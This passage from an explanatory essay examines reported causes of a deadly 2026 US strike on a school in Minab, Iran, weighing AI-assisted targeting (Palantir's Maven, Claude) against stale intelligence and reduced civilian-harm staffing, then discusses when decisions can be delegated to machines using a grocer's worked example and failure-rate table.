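AI's role in the strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a careful comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, would have revealed the school.

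By September the reported findings had changed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says that Pentagon investigators named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one of the causes, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images. The fullest summary, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), comes from a partisan newsletter relaying a Bloomberg investigation. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence on a site was old or inconsistent, but it gave no warning about Minab.

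If that is right, they made the same mistake as the students in the flight simulator, who assumed all was well because the computer gave no warning. But the newsletter's headline is overstated, because old data and staff cuts were also to blame, according to the reported findings. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Lawfare also stresses the safeguards that the Pentagon had scrapped.

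Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This doesn't prove that the old software malfunctioned, since a program can work as designed and still lack a check that its users assume it has. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

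Accounts also differ on what Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven, was doing. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

The two explanations overlap because an old database would have misled a human planner and a machine alike. The people who approved the strike were apparently relying on the same wrong record, so more time for review would have done little to catch the error unless they also checked another source. In the Mars case, the engineers had pictures that Claude hadn't seen. In Minab, the second source could have been a recent satellite image or a list of local businesses, and a machine could have searched either one for every target.

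Speed still mattered because it raised the number of strikes, and more strikes at the same error rate produce more failures. An irreversible failure rate of 0.1%, the rate left after the grocer's review, would mean 13 such failures among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days. But the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people review targets at the same time and usually review fixed sites, such as this compound, in advance.

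Nobody outside the military can say whether Maven makes such errors more or less common, and the military may not know either. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, reports that the US military says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning, so it can't compare error rates with and without the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision.

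Maven's plans also served a goal that people had chosen. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems are good at generating targets but don't address whether hitting more of them leads to victory. By July the commander had reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in November.

### Who should decide?

Some argue that people should keep making high-stakes decisions, however good machines become. A person may know something the machine doesn't, and can ask whether the goal still makes sense. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Someone also has to answer for a bad decision, although keeping officers in charge of targeting hasn't yet produced a public accounting for Minab.

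The opposing position is that a proven system should decide alone where human review adds mistakes or delay. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

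The grocer's example suggests why. The machine's plans fail 4% of the time, and hers fail 10% of the time. Whenever she rejects the machine's plan, she uses her own.

| Reviewer | Bad plans she rejects | Good plans she rejects | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Unskilled | 20% | 30% | 6.2% |

A skilled reviewer cuts the failure rate almost in half, but an unskilled one makes it higher than it would be with no reviewer. Even an unskilled reviewer might be worth having if she were good at spotting irreversible failures, since the figures give equal weight to all failures.

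A machine also has to act alone when human instructions would arrive too late. Perseverance steers around rocks by itself because a warning from Earth would not reach it in time. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but lose public support after a single bad one. Calling a system "proven" requires a record like the one a car company can build by counting accidents per mile over many similar trips. A military that doesn't record which strikes used AI has no such figure, and neither does anyone who wants a machine to choose a three-year strategy.

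The case for delegating decisions to machines is strongest when the decisions come up often, their results come quickly and are recorded, and mistakes do little damage. When a mistake can't be undone, a person should decide, but only if she has the time and skill to reject the machine's plan and at least one source of information that the machine didn't use. Otherwise, her approval adds little protection, and it would be better to slow down or choose a plan that can be stopped or reversed.

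For the grocer, this might mean letting the machine place any order under $500 that the supplier would take back, and approving all other orders herself. She should also plan an occasional week without it, because if she stops planning altogether, she will gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad plan.
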